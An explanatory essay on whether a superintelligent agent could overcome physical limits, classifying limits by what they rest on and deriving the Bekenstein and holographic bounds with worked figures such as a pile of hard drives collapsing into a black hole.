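# Whether a sufficiently intelligent agent could overcome physical limits such as the holographic bound

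## What it would mean to overcome a physical limit

According to the holographic bound, there is a maximum amount of information that a room could hold, whatever materials and skills engineers had. This maximum depends on the area of the walls, floor and ceiling rather than on the room's volume. Doubling the room's length, width and height makes its volume eight times larger but the maximum only four times larger. The physicist Raphael Bousso, in *The holographic principle*, puts the maximum at 1.4 × 10⁶⁹ bits for each square metre of surface.

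If the holographic bound is true, it applies to any agent that stores information, however intelligent. Whether a sufficiently intelligent agent could still overcome it depends partly on physics and partly on what we mean by "overcome" and "intelligent", which are both vague. People ask the same question about the speed of light, the energy required for computing and the finite resources of an expanding universe.

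### Breaking a limit, going round it, getting closer to it

A physical limit is a statement that no process of a given kind can exceed a stated quantity. Anyone who exceeds that quantity with such a process has shown that the limit, or the theory behind it, is false. For example, Aristotelian physics held that nobody could create an empty space. *Goedel and Physics* recounts how medieval physicists devised thought experiments to see whether a vacuum could exist even for an instant, then argued about what would prevent it. Today, manufacturers make vacuum flasks by pumping the air out of the gap between two walls. A trace of gas remains, so a strict Aristotelian could still object, but the gap does not refill.

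Going round a limit means reaching the goal by a process that the limit does not cover, while the limit stays true. For an agent that cares about results, this is often as good as breaking the limit. For example, heat never passes by itself from a colder thing to a warmer one, but a refrigerator can move heat from cold milk into a warm kitchen because a motor drives the transfer. The kitchen gains more heat than the milk loses, and no physical law is broken.

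In the mildest sense, overcoming a physical limit means getting closer to it than anyone thought possible. For example, no lamp can give out more energy as light than it takes in as electricity. Filament bulbs fell far short of that limit because they turned most of the electricity into heat, and LED bulbs come much closer. Anyone who judged what lamps could do by filament bulbs would have greatly underestimated them, but LED bulbs still obey the conservation of energy.

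Many claims about superintelligent machines involve approaching physical limits rather than exceeding them. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that machines could get much closer to physical limits than brains do. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if a machine needed a thousand sequential transistor steps to do the work of one neural spike, it could still think about 10,000 times faster than a person. This figure is illustrative and says little about how to build such a mind, but reaching it wouldn't require breaking any law of physics. The objection that physical laws are absolute, whether or not it is correct, therefore doesn't address this claim.

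### Two positions, and where they differ

On one view, known physics limits every agent, however intelligent. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) infers that because agents are physical, any agent has a finite memory, a finite rate of computing and a finite channel to its surroundings. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that even artificial superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and that fundamental physical limits would certainly apply to it. They use the term for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects intelligence to eventually find ways around many obstacles, such as slow experiments and missing instruments, but not around the laws of physics.

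On the other view, the limits are features of our present theories, and a more intelligent agent would find what those theories miss. Physicists have revised their list of impossibilities before, and it would be a coincidence if the current list were final. The holographic bound is a natural candidate for revision. Bousso, who gave it its most general form, writes that the known laws of physics do not logically imply it, and that it may still prove incorrect or merely accidental. Some people who rely on limits in their own work partly agree. Anders Sandberg, who studies very long-range futures, called them "a fairly solid thing I can lean on" in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Physical limits and the long-term future* (2024), but also expected some nasty surprises. Sandberg put the chance that the speed of light is a true limit at about 99 per cent.

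The two camps can agree that no agent could do what the true laws of nature rule out. *Constructor Theory* (2012), which proposes restating physics in terms of which tasks are possible and which are impossible, makes this nearly true by definition. It calls an obstacle "parochial" if we fail at a possible task only because we lack knowledge or wealth, whereas an obstacle that had to remain no matter what anyone knew would itself express a law of nature. The essay *The Power of Intelligence* similarly defines a superintelligence as having arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large computing resources, while still obeying the physical laws of our universe. By that definition, a superintelligence could not overcome any limit those laws impose.

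Whether the laws in textbooks are the true laws of nature remains open. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* distinguishes laws of nature, which are literally true, from laws of science, which are people's attempts to state them and are mostly approximations. General relativity, for instance, is a human construction that may or may not match the world in every respect. Amodei's wording shifts between the two ideas. He writes that certain laws "appear to be unbreakable", which is a claim about our evidence, and a few lines later that physical laws "are absolute", which is a claim about the world.

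The encyclopedia's distinction between doomed projects and failed ones is useful here. For centuries people tried to build powered flying machines and failed; people also tried to build perpetual motion machines and failed. Going by the attempts alone, nobody could have told the two apart. Flight had merely failed so far, whereas a machine that creates energy from nothing is doomed. (Philosophers dispute whether laws of nature govern events or only describe them, but on both accounts the physically impossible never happens anywhere, so the dispute makes no difference to what an agent can achieve.)

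It may be impossible to know for certain which kind of project one is looking at. Hossenfelder (2010) argues in *At the Frontier of Knowledge* that it is ultimately impossible to settle what is possible in physics. One reason physicists have for calling something impossible is a no-go theorem, a mathematical proof that a theory excludes it. But the proof rests on premises about the world, and those might be false. If Hossenfelder is right, the most anyone can reach is a well-founded degree of confidence, like Sandberg's 99 per cent, which is still a great deal to know.

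### What "sufficiently intelligent" adds

An agent might surpass us by reasoning better, by running more experiments or by commanding more resources, and these help in different ways.

Better reasoning helps most with finding ways around a limit. Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power, including faster thinking, larger working memory and perfect copying of whole minds and their memories. An agent with these advantages could check the derivation of a limit line by line, spot an unnoticed assumption, and search more designs than human engineers could ever consider. However, reasoning does not settle which of two theories is right when both fit all the data so far. Amodei gives the example of particle physics, where ingenious people have produced a wide range of theories but lack the measurements to decide among them. Superintelligence might not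 help much there, apart from getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Ord (2026) argues more generally in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge. The same is true of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that scores best on average over all computable tasks. AIXI is a learning procedure, and Genewein and colleagues note that the theory around it limits how much any intelligent system can learn from a given amount of data.

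Breaking a physical limit would take experiments, because only an observation can show that a well-supported law fails. Physical processes limit how fast each experiment can run. Many experiments also have to be done in sequence, each building on the last, and Amodei suggests that this may set a minimum time for a large project that no further intelligence can shorten. A clever agent would waste fewer experiments and might invent instruments we have not thought of, but it would still have to wait for the results.

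More matter, energy and space mainly let an agent do more within physical limits. Ord distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself from the limits of intelligence per unit of resource. Even with the best possible algorithms and hardware, a civilisation around our sun has only one of the galaxy's some 200 billion stars, and its growth beyond that is slow. Under the holographic bound, an agent that runs out of storage can take over a larger region, which has a larger surface and can therefore hold more data, but this does not raise the maximum for the original region. A less intelligent civilisation spread over a galaxy could therefore store more data than a more intelligent agent confined to one planet, but if the bound is false, the more intelligent agent would be more likely to discover this, given a laboratory.

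### The physics vocabulary

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible arrangements (ten 2s multiplied together), so recording which one they are in takes ten bits. A quantum state is the fullest description of a physical system that quantum mechanics allows, and two states are distinct when some measurement can tell them apart with certainty. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of distinct states a system could be in, so it measures how much information the system can hold. Storing ten bits, for example, takes at least 1,024 distinct states.

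*TASI lectures on the Holographic Principle* gives a simple example in which information capacity grows with volume. A grid of particles, spaced a distance *a* apart, fills a volume V, and each particle can point up or down. The V/a³ particles have 2 to the power V/a³ possible states, so the grid can hold V/a³ bits. (Physicists usually take the natural logarithm, in which case each bit counts as about 0.69 units of entropy.) The holographic bound does not allow capacity to keep growing with volume, because of gravity. *The Holographic Principle for General Backgrounds* explains that the vast majority of the states counted this way have so much energy that the system would not be stable under its own gravity.

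Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not, on the whole, decrease. Milk stirred into coffee stays mixed because the cup's roughly 10²⁴ molecules have vastly more mixed arrangements than separated ones. Sandberg summarized the law on Clearer Thinking by saying that the world moves towards more probable states. The law is statistical, so a handful of molecules may briefly unmix, but in practice a whole cup never will. Because the law applies to isolated systems, a refrigerator can lower the entropy of its contents as long as it raises the entropy of the kitchen by at least as much.

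People trust the second law of thermodynamics largely because of its experimental record. McConnell (1958), in *Whittaker's correlation of physics and philosophy*, discusses "postulates of impotence", statements that something cannot be done, such as that no one can build a perpetual motion machine. The mathematician Edmund Whittaker regarded them as convictions formed through countless experiments. The holographic bound has no such record, since no laboratory has come close to storing as much information in a region as the bound allows.

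The case for the holographic bound comes from black holes. A black hole is a region whose gravity is so strong that nothing gets out except faint quantum radiation, and its horizon is the boundary of that region. Physicists assign a black hole an entropy proportional to the area of its horizon, and the holographic bound extends that idea to everything else. In the formulation in Bekenstein's *Holographic Bound from Second Law*, a system's entropy is at most a quarter of the area of a surface around it, in Planck units.

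Those units come from the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, which combines the strength of gravity, the basic constant of quantum mechanics and the speed of light. A Planck area is the square of that length. Describing this scale requires a quantum theory of space and time, which physicists do not have. Sandberg explained that, on present theory, a measurement this fine would take so much energy in so small a space that a black hole should form. The region where the holographic bound might fail is therefore very hard for an agent to experiment on, although this obstacle also depends on the theories in question.

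### The order of the work

When judging a claimed limit, it makes sense to ask first whether it rests on well-tested laws, a conjecture, one particular design, or circumstances that could change. The next step is to derive the limit, which shows its premises, and then to check whether those premises hold and exactly what quantity it limits. A proper search for loopholes has to come after these steps, because a loophole is a process that the limit's exact wording doesn't cover.

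Deriving a physical limit reveals little about how often such derivations are wrong. Judging that requires looking at the record of earlier limits, including those that were overturned and those that held. That record, together with the known gaps in physics, gives some basis for estimating what an agent could gain by discovering new laws. The estimate is unlikely to be exactly zero, so the remaining task is to plan around limits that are probably real but might not be.

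## Sorting limits by what they rest on

A solar cell with a single layer of light-absorbing material can turn at most about a third of the energy in ordinary sunlight into electricity. Manufacturers already exceed this calculated maximum by stacking layers of different materials, each suited to a different part of the spectrum, whereas nobody knows how to exceed the speed of light.

A limit is fundamental if it follows from the true laws of nature, and so holds no matter what anyone knows. It is provisional if it rests on an unproved conjecture, an incomplete theory, a particular design or a circumstance that could change. Since nobody has a list of the true laws, we have to sort limits by our current understanding of their premises, and we may need to revise the sorting later. The holographic bound is provisional today, but deriving it from a well-tested theory of quantum gravity would give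 us much stronger reason to consider it fundamental.

### Six questions to ask of a limit

It makes sense to begin with the premises that are easiest to change.

1. Would a different design avoid the limit? If so, it is a fact about the design.
2. Would the limit lapse if the laws stayed the same but the universe had different contents or a different history? Then it is a fact about the present universe.
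3. Has anyone derived it from well-tested laws? If not, it is a conjecture.
4. Would it disappear if physicists replaced one particular theory? Then it is a consequence of that theory.
5. Does it apply to every force and every kind of matter, including any that nobody has found? Then it is a general principle. Many general principles come from symmetries, which are changes that make no difference to the laws, such as running an experiment tomorrow instead of today.
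6. Would it hold under any laws of physics at all? Only theorems of logic and mathematics pass this test.

Many limits have several premises, and a limit is only as secure as the weakest of them. In *Constructor Theory*, the physicist David Deutsch observes that disputes over whether people could build quantum computers or achieve controlled fusion have depended more on the participants' intuitions than on fundamental theory. A valid argument that something is impossible must have some law of nature among its premises, so anyone who asserts a limit should be able to name that law.

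| Limit | What it rules out | What it rests on | What would have to be false, or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting problem | A program that can tell of every program whether it ever stops | A theorem of logic, plus a premise about physical computers | The theorem can't fail, but physical computers might turn out to be stronger than the theorem assumes |
| Conservation of energy | Getting energy from nothing | A symmetry: the laws are the same at all times | The laws would have to vary with time |
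| Speed of light | Sending a signal faster than light | A symmetry: the laws are the same for all steadily moving observers; also, causes come before effects | Some observers would have to be special, or some effects would have to precede their causes |
| Second law of thermodynamics | A machine whose only effect is to turn heat into work | A general principle, with a statistical basis | Some process would have to lower total entropy reliably |
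| Landauer limit | Erasing a bit without releasing a certain minimum of heat | The second law, applied to memory | The second law, or the link between information and entropy |
| No-cloning | Copying an unknown quantum state exactly | One theory, quantum mechanics | The quantum rule for how combinations of states evolve |
| Stability of the proton | A proton decaying into lighter particles | A conservation law of undecided status | Some rare or high-energy process would have to break that law |
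| Holographic bound | Storing more information in a region than its surface area allows | An unproved conjecture | Some system would have to hold more entropy than a quarter of its surface area in Planck units |
| Cosmic horizon | Reaching galaxies beyond a certain distance | The present expansion of the universe, plus the speed of light | The expansion would have to stop accelerating, or something would have to outrun light |
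| Single-layer solar cell | Turning more than about a third of sunlight into electricity | One design | Nothing: add more layers |

Even the limits that look secure have qualifications. The symmetry behind energy conservation doesn't hold for an expanding universe as a whole, so physicists apply the law to regions small enough that the expansion doesn't matter.

### Undecidability, and why logic needs help from physics

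The halting problem is the closest thing in the table to an absolute limit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* explains the proof. If a checking program always gave the right answer, a programmer could write a contrary program that runs the checker and does the opposite of what it predicts, running for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs for ever". Applied to its own description, the contrary program would stop if and only if it didn't stop. So the checker cannot exist, however intelligent its author.

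The same obstacle appears in physics. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no general method can tell whether a material has a spectral gap, meaning a definite minimum energy needed to lift it out of its lowest-energy state. They designed an imaginary material that has a gap if a given computation stops and no gap if it runs forever. A general method for finding gaps would therefore solve the halting problem.

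These results concern idealised systems with something infinite in them, such as an endless grid of atoms. A real lump of metal has a finite number of atoms, so one could in principle list all their configurations, and undecidability would not be the obstacle. A real agent would instead run out of memory and time, because the list would be far too long for any physical computer. The proofs also don't rule out solving particular cases. Theorists might still calculate the gap of copper, according to Quanta Magazine. Similarly, an agent could work out whether many particular programs stop.

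Turing's theorem is about Turing machines, which are idealised computers that work step by step on an endless tape. Whether every physical computer is subject to the same limit is a question for physics. *Constructor Theory* compares the belief that logic alone settles this question with Kant's belief that we know the geometry of space for certain, which general relativity contradicted. Under different laws of physics, a machine might finish infinitely many steps in a finite time, and could then report whether any ordinary program halts. *Book Review*, a summary of Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, says that Deutsch therefore counts facts about what we can't prove as facts about physics. No well-tested physics provides such a machine, and Turing's argument would apply again to the stronger machines, none of which could predict whether every machine of its own kind halts. So some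 version of the halting problem would remain under any laws, though perhaps not the version that applies to us.

### Deutsch's argument that there is no third category

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that anything the laws of nature don't forbid can be achieved with the right knowledge. The newsletter post *Travelling at the speed of light* (in/congruent, 2023) reproduces the passage.

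1. Take any change to physical objects that one can describe, such as turning raw materials into a radio telescope, and specify the time and resources available.
2. Suppose that no technology could ever bring this change about, whatever its builders knew.
3. That permanent failure would be a regularity in nature, and people could test it.
4. Every regularity in nature has an explanation.
5. The explanation would itself be a law of nature, or a consequence of one.
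6. So the laws of nature forbid the change, and anything they do not forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge.

An obvious objection is that this is true by definition. If we call anything that permanently stops everybody a law of nature, then only laws of nature permanently stop everybody. *Book Review* grants that the conclusion looks like a tautology but reads Deutsch as making the stronger claim that no knowledge is off limits to humans. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* gives a similar reply.

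The stronger claim is not a tautology, but the six steps don't establish it. At most they show that the right knowledge would be enough, not that anyone could get it. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* objects that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes, so there may be things our brains cannot grasp. This is a better objection to optimism about humans than to optimism about a much more intelligent agent, which might not share our blind spots but could have others.

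Step 4 also makes a substantive claim about the world. Some things may simply never happen, with no explanation for the regularity. Deutsch accepts that there may be something possible that nobody ever does well, and calls this an accidental regularity. The argument therefore depends on a firm distinction between accidents and laws, which some philosophers dispute.

As Deutsch states it, the argument includes time, resources and starting conditions in the description of the change. *Constructor Theory* gives the example of turning a mass *m* of hydrogen into a larger mass *M* of gold. By Einstein's relation between mass and energy, this takes at least (*M* − *m*)*c*² of energy, or about 90 trillion joules for each extra gram. The laws of physics forbid the change with less energy than that, but a particle accelerator could in principle do it with much more.

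Limits that depend on starting conditions are harder to classify. A change might be possible given conditions that existed in the early universe but that nobody could recreate today. Deutsch calls a task "pharaonic" if it includes obtaining everything needed to perform it, after the pharaoh who made slaves find their own materials for bricks. Whether such a task is possible depends partly on what resources are available. Deutsch hopes that the right principles would also determine the universe's initial state, and so settle these cases, but this is a conjecture. Until someone shows that they do, "forbidden by the laws of nature" has to include tasks ruled out by what our universe happens to contain.

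Knowledge also takes time to acquire. Suppose a city has a day to stop an epidemic, but the necessary experiments take a year. Deutsch's conclusion would still be true, and stopping the epidemic might be achievable given the right knowledge, but nobody in the city could acquire that knowledge in time.

The argument refers to the true laws, not the known ones, so it doesn't favour either side in a dispute about the speed of light or the holographic bound. Deutsch gives faster-than-light communication as an example of something the laws forbid, but that prohibition comes from relativity, not from the six steps, so someone who thinks relativity is wrong could accept every step. The physicist Barnum (2012), reviewing *The Beginning of Infinity*, calls its conclusions "often sweeping" and points out that Deutsch also holds that our best theories may well be false. In that case, any list of forbidden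 things we derive from them may be false too. The argument does challenge the idea that an obstacle could be permanent even though no law requires it, which makes it useful against pessimism about solar cells.

### Physics as a list of possible and impossible tasks

Deutsch and the physicist Chiara Marletto have built constructor theory on this division. Physicists usually start from an initial state and laws of motion and work out what happens next. Constructor theory instead starts from which tasks are possible and which are impossible.

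A constructor is anything that can cause a change and remain able to cause it again. Catalysts and heat engines come close. A task specifies what goes in and what comes out. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a constructor could perform it and how well the constructor could keep its ability to do so. Otherwise, it is impossible.

*Constructor Theory* illustrates the difference with a perpetual motion machine. One could tell the inventor that the machine will not work because a certain axle exerts too little torque on a wheel. This is true, but the inventor may spend years improving the axle. One could instead say that it would violate a conservation law, which rules out every other version of the machine too.

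This approach also shows that some limits rest on more premises than people realise. Conservation of energy alone does not rule out perpetual motion. If a system's energy could fall without limit, that system could supply another with energy for ever while the total stayed the same. To rule this out, physicists also need the fact that energy has a lowest possible value. Constructor theory combines the two premises in the statement that a task is impossible if it would change the total energy of the things it acts on.

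Whether a task is possible is also a different question from whether a process is compatible with the laws of motion, a distinction central to *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016). The known laws of motion work equally well backwards, so they allow milk to separate from coffee by itself. It doesn't follow that anyone could build a device that separated cup after cup without using up anything else. *Counterfactuals in Macroscopic Quantum Physics* (2025) describes how constructor theory can therefore state irreversibility exactly, as one task being possible while the opposite task is impossible. For example, it is possible to turn work entirely into heat, but not to turn heat entirely into work with no other effect.

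If constructor theory is right, its principles apply even to laws that nobody has discovered yet. Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral (2026), in *Tests of constructor theory*, avoid the mathematics of quantum theory partly for this reason, so that the principles could carry over to whatever theory comes next. They list perfect cloning, perpetual motion and faster-than-light signalling among the impossibilities that physicists already treat as foundational. Ball (2021), in *Not everything that can happen does happen*, notes that some quantum theorists are similarly trying to derive quantum mechanics from statements such as no-cloning. If they are right, no-cloning belongs higher up the table, as a principle that quantum mechanics has to satisfy.

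Despite their name, the principles of constructor theory are conjectures. One is that any combination of possible tasks is also possible. Marletto and colleagues take this to mean that the laws of motion set no limit on how deeply computers can nest one computation inside another. This seems hard to reconcile with the universe's accelerating expansion, which leaves each agent with a finite amount of matter and energy, so at least one of the two ideas may need revising.

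Experimenters can test constructor theory's principles in the same way as conservation of energy, by testing theories that obey them or by attempting a task that they rule out. Marletto and colleagues describe experiments that have demonstrated a kind of irreversibility predicted by the theory, but these don't test the limits on signalling or storage. Ball complains that Marletto's popular book on constructor theory offers too few concrete advantages of the approach. Ord (2014), in *New theory probes the fundamental limits of technology*, welcomed the theory as a direct way to ask what technology could ultimately build, but thought it too early to say what role it would have. For now, constructor theory is more useful for stating limits precisely than for finding out which ones are real.

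### Which limits would survive a new theory

In the newspaper article *What Is the Theory of Relativity?*, Einstein (1919) described most theories in physics as constructive. They build up complicated phenomena from simple parts that the theorist supposes to exist, as when physicists explain the behaviour of a gas by the motion of its molecules. A principle theory instead starts from a general fact known from experience, such as the impossibility of perpetual motion, and works out what every process must therefore satisfy. Einstein's examples are thermodynamics and relativity.

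A limit that comes from a model of a system's parts may disappear when physicists replace the model, but one that comes from a principle should apply to the new model too. In *Einstein Was Not a Flat Physicalist*, Weinstein (2025) reads Einstein as holding that principles restrict which constructive theories (those built from a model of the parts) are acceptable, while the theories themselves remain open to revision. On this view, the speed of light limit and the second law are more likely to survive a change of theory than, say, a limit derived from a particular model of a semiconductor.

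Principles can still fail. Einstein wrote that if a single conclusion drawn from relativity proved wrong, the theory would have to be abandoned, since modifying part of it seemed impossible. The same article mentions conservation of mass, a principle that did not survive intact because relativity merged it into conservation of energy. According to *Operational Theories as Structural Realism* (2022), Einstein regarded principle theories as inferior, a way to make progress until someone found a constructive theory. Brown and Pooley's *Minkowski space-time* also reports that Einstein thought constructive theories explained more. A constructive theory can also reveal exceptions to a principle, as the molecular theory of heat did for the second law, though nobody has used such an exception to build a working perpetual motion machine.

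In *Conservation Laws in Scientific Explanations*, the philosopher Marc Lange (2011) asks whether conservation of energy is a constraint that any force has to satisfy or a coincidence, which bears even more directly on undiscovered physics. He imagines a force that makes still water in a container start circulating by itself. Newton's laws of motion would allow this force, but conservation of energy would not. If conservation of energy is a constraint, it explains why no such force exists. If it is a coincidence, gravity conserves energy because of the law of gravity, electricity does so because of the laws of electricity, and nothing explains why they agree. Lange compares this to two people who go to the same mall on the same afternoon for unrelated reasons.

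The test is whether energy would still have been conserved if there had been additional kinds of force. If so, an agent could not get free energy from an undiscovered force.

There is some evidence that the answer is yes. Conservation of energy follows from a symmetry, that the laws are the same at all times, and Lange quotes the physicist Eugene Wigner's view that conservation laws derived from such symmetries hold independently of any particular theory of forces. (We can also derive the symmetry from the conservation law, so *Are Symmetry Principles Meta Laws* questions why we should treat the symmetry as the explanation.) Energy conservation also held for a force discovered later. In the 1920s, energy seemed to go missing in a type of radioactive decay. Wolfgang Pauli guessed that unseen particles were carrying it away, and the particles turned out to exist. Later experiments on the same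 type of decay disproved a different principle, that the laws are the same in a mirror. The forces known earlier had obeyed both principles, so physicists couldn't have predicted from those forces alone which principle would last.

Physicists do not yet know whether the proton is stable. It is the lightest of the particles called baryons, so if the number of baryons (counting antibaryons as negative) never changes, an isolated proton has nothing to decay into. But Lange (2012), in *There sweep great general principles*, explains that this conservation law may only reflect the forces that matter at fairly low energies, in which case protons might be extremely long-lived rather than stable. Lange leaves it to science to decide which laws are constraints. Andersen (2018), in *A pragmatist challenge to constraint laws*, doubts that this is simply an empirical matter. Experiments can show that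 a newly found force obeys a conservation law, but not that every possible force would have to.

Followers of David Hume reject the idea that laws constrain anything. In the philosopher David Lewis's version of this view, the laws are the regularities in the best summary of everything that ever happens, meaning the true summary that best balances simplicity against information. A limit then holds because nothing ever exceeds it. *Constructor Theory* is explicitly incompatible with this view, since it treats some tasks as possible even if nobody ever performs them.

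Humeans can still expect some limits to outlast our theories. Hicks (2018), in *What Everyone Should Say About Symmetries*, argues that symmetries are very general facts about events, and that physicists keep them when theories change because the experiments that supported the old theories also supported the symmetries. A new theory must either have the same symmetries or show how they arise at the scales and energies where the old theory worked. This gives good reason to trust limits based on symmetries within the range people have tested, and weaker reason outside it. Dewar and Weatherall, in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, object that Humeans can't explain why experiments in a few laboratories should reveal laws that hold everywhere. If they are right, Humeans have trouble justifying confidence in any limit, including those everyone accepts.

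Bousso worries that the holographic bound may be accidental, which would make it a coincidence in Lange's sense. The known kinds of matter may each obey the bound for different reasons. An agent that discovered another kind might then store more information than the bound allows. If the bound is a constraint, any new kind of matter will obey it too, and the agent will have to look for another way around it.

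## Deriving the holographic bound and putting numbers to it

The holographic bound grew out of an attempt to reconcile black holes with the second law of thermodynamics. If someone drops a box of hot gas into a black hole, the gas disappears along with its entropy. Once the black hole has settled down, outside observers can measure only its mass, electric charge and spin, whatever fell in. Total entropy seems to have decreased, which the second law forbids.

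### Giving black holes an entropy

In the early 1970s, Jacob Bekenstein proposed that the black hole itself gains entropy. Stephen Hawking had recently proved that, without quantum effects, the area of a horizon never shrinks. Entropy never falls either, and Bekenstein took the horizon's area to be a measure of the black hole's entropy.

Bekenstein (1973), in *Black Holes and Entropy*, made a black hole's entropy proportional to its horizon area, after first considering the square root of the area. For a black hole without spin or charge, that square root is proportional to the mass. When two black holes merge, outsiders lose information, so the entropy should rise. If entropy were proportional to mass, the merged black hole would have to be heavier than the original two together, but it is lighter because gravitational waves carry energy away. Entropy proportional to area does rise, because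 Hawking's theorem guarantees that the merged horizon has a larger area than the original two combined.

Entropy is a pure number, so Bekenstein had to divide the black hole's horizon area by some other area. General relativity alone doesn't supply one. Bekenstein turned to quantum physics "in desperation" and found only one universal candidate, the square of the Planck length. The entropy of a black hole was therefore its horizon area in Planck units, multiplied by an unknown number that was probably not far from one.

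Other physicists had a good reason to doubt this. Adding energy to something at temperature T raises its entropy by the energy divided by T. A black hole that gave off no radiation would have a temperature of zero, so its entropy would be infinite, but Bekenstein had proposed a finite one (Witten 2021). Hawking removed the objection in 1974 by calculating that quantum effects make black holes radiate as warm bodies do.

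Hawking's temperature also fixes the unknown ratio of entropy to area. In units where the constants of nature equal one, a black hole of mass M, without spin or charge, has a horizon area of 16πM² and a temperature of 1/(8πM). Adding a small amount of mass raises the entropy by that amount divided by the temperature, or 8πM times the added mass. Summing these increases from zero mass up to M gives an entropy of 4πM², a quarter of the horizon area.

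Nobody has detected this radiation from a black hole. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would be less than a ten-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, far colder than the radiation that fills space. Physicists trust the factor of one quarter partly because other calculations agree with it. Bousso singles out a 1996 calculation by Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa, who used string theory to count the quantum states of some special black holes and got exactly the same formula.

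Bekenstein used this entropy to restate the second law: the entropy of ordinary matter plus the entropy of black holes never decreases. Physicists call this the generalized second law, and both derivations of the holographic bound depend on it.

### Lowering a box into a black hole

The generalized second law would be false if a box of a given size and energy could hold unlimited entropy. How much a black hole grows depends on the energy that falls in, so dropping in a box with enough entropy would lower the total entropy. Bekenstein's 1981 paper, *Universal upper bound on the entropy-to-energy ratio for bounded systems*, argued that if the law holds, there must be a limit on the entropy the box can hold.

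The limit is tightest when the box adds as little energy as possible to the black hole. The following argument uses the same units as before.

1. Take a box with total energy E that just fits inside a sphere of radius R. Lower it slowly on a rope towards a much larger black hole of mass M.
2. The box pulls on the rope as it descends and does work at the other end, like the weight that drives a grandfather clock. It therefore has less energy to give the black hole than it had far away.
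3. Let go when the box is about to touch the horizon, with its centre a distance R above it. At that height only a fraction R/4M of the original energy is left, so the black hole gains ER/4M.
4. The black hole's entropy rises by 8πM for each unit of mass, so it gains 8πM × ER/4M, which is 2πER.
5. The box's entropy has disappeared. Since the total cannot have fallen, the box held at most 2πER.

In ordinary units, this is the Bekenstein bound:

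S ≤ 2πkER/ħc

Here S is the entropy, k is Boltzmann's constant, ħ is the reduced Planck constant (the basic constant of quantum mechanics) and c is the speed of light. The black hole's mass and the strength of gravity have both cancelled out, so the limit depends only on the box and applies even if there is no black hole nearby. Roughly, storing information takes energy, and storing the same amount in a smaller space takes more energy.

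Bekenstein's *How does the entropy/information bound work?* (2004) stresses that E has to be the total energy of a complete system, including the mass of its particles and of any walls that hold them in. Step 3 has been the most controversial, because quantum radiation near the horizon would partly hold the box up.

### From energy to area

The Bekenstein bound lets a box hold more entropy if it has more energy, but gravity limits the energy. A black hole of radius R has a mass of Rc²/2G, where G is Newton's gravitational constant. Anything heavier that fitted inside that radius would already have become a larger black hole. The most energy that a sphere of radius R can contain is therefore this mass times c², or Rc⁴/2G. Substituting it for E gives:

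S ≤ 2πk × (Rc⁴/2G) × R/ħc = πkR²c³/Għ

The Planck area is Għ/c³ and the surface area of the sphere is 4πR², so the right-hand side is k times a quarter of the surface area in Planck units. *Bounds on the Entropy* (1983) pointed out this consequence two years after Bekenstein's paper. A black hole reaches both limits exactly, but the Bekenstein bound is stricter for anything less dense.

The argument about the box assumes that the box's own gravity is weak, but the substitution applies the result to an object whose gravity is as strong as it can be. In *The World as a Hologram* (1994), Susskind gave a more direct argument, which he credited to Bekenstein. Suppose that a region holds more entropy than the largest black hole that would fit inside it, but has less energy than that black hole. Adding matter until the region has just enough energy to collapse would produce a black hole whose entropy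 is a quarter of its area. That is less entropy than the region held at the start, even before counting the entropy of the added matter. This would violate the generalized second law, so if we trust that law, no such region can exist.

The collapse argument doesn't depend on what the region contains, so it seems to cover storage devices that nobody has thought of. But it does assume the generalized second law, general relativity's account of how black holes form, and the formula for their entropy. Bousso's more careful version also requires the region to be roughly spherical and to keep its size for long enough, and the added matter to arrive without expelling any of the contents. An agent that wanted to store more than the bound allows would look for a system that breaks one of these conditions.

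### Piling up hard drives

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Adam Brown*, the physicist Adam Brown describes an apparently easy way to beat any limit based on area, which is to keep adding hard drives to a pile. The data they hold grows with the pile's volume, while the bound grows only with its surface area, so it seems that a large enough pile must exceed the bound.

Suppose each drive holds 25 terabytes, or 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, has a mass of 0.7 kilograms and takes up 0.4 litres. A round pile of these drives would exceed the bound at a radius of about 8 × 10⁵¹ metres, which is some 10²⁵ times the radius of the observable universe. But the mass of the pile also grows with its volume, whereas the most mass that a sphere can contain without becoming a black hole grows only with its radius. The pile would therefore become a black hole at a radius of about 3 × 10¹¹ metres,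 twice the distance from the Earth to the Sun. (This is generous, since a real pile would crush itself much earlier.)

When the pile collapses, the drives would hold about 6 × 10⁵² bits, less than one part in 10⁴⁰ of the roughly 1.6 × 10⁹³ bits the bound would allow. Patel asked whether the two numbers might nearly balance, and Brown replied that they are "nowhere close".

### How much a kilogram could hold

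A sphere with a radius of one metre has a surface area of 12.6 square metres. At 1.4 × 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre, the holographic bound limits it to about 1.7 × 10⁷⁰ bits. Only a black hole would reach that limit, and one of this size has a mass of 6.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms, more than Saturn's.

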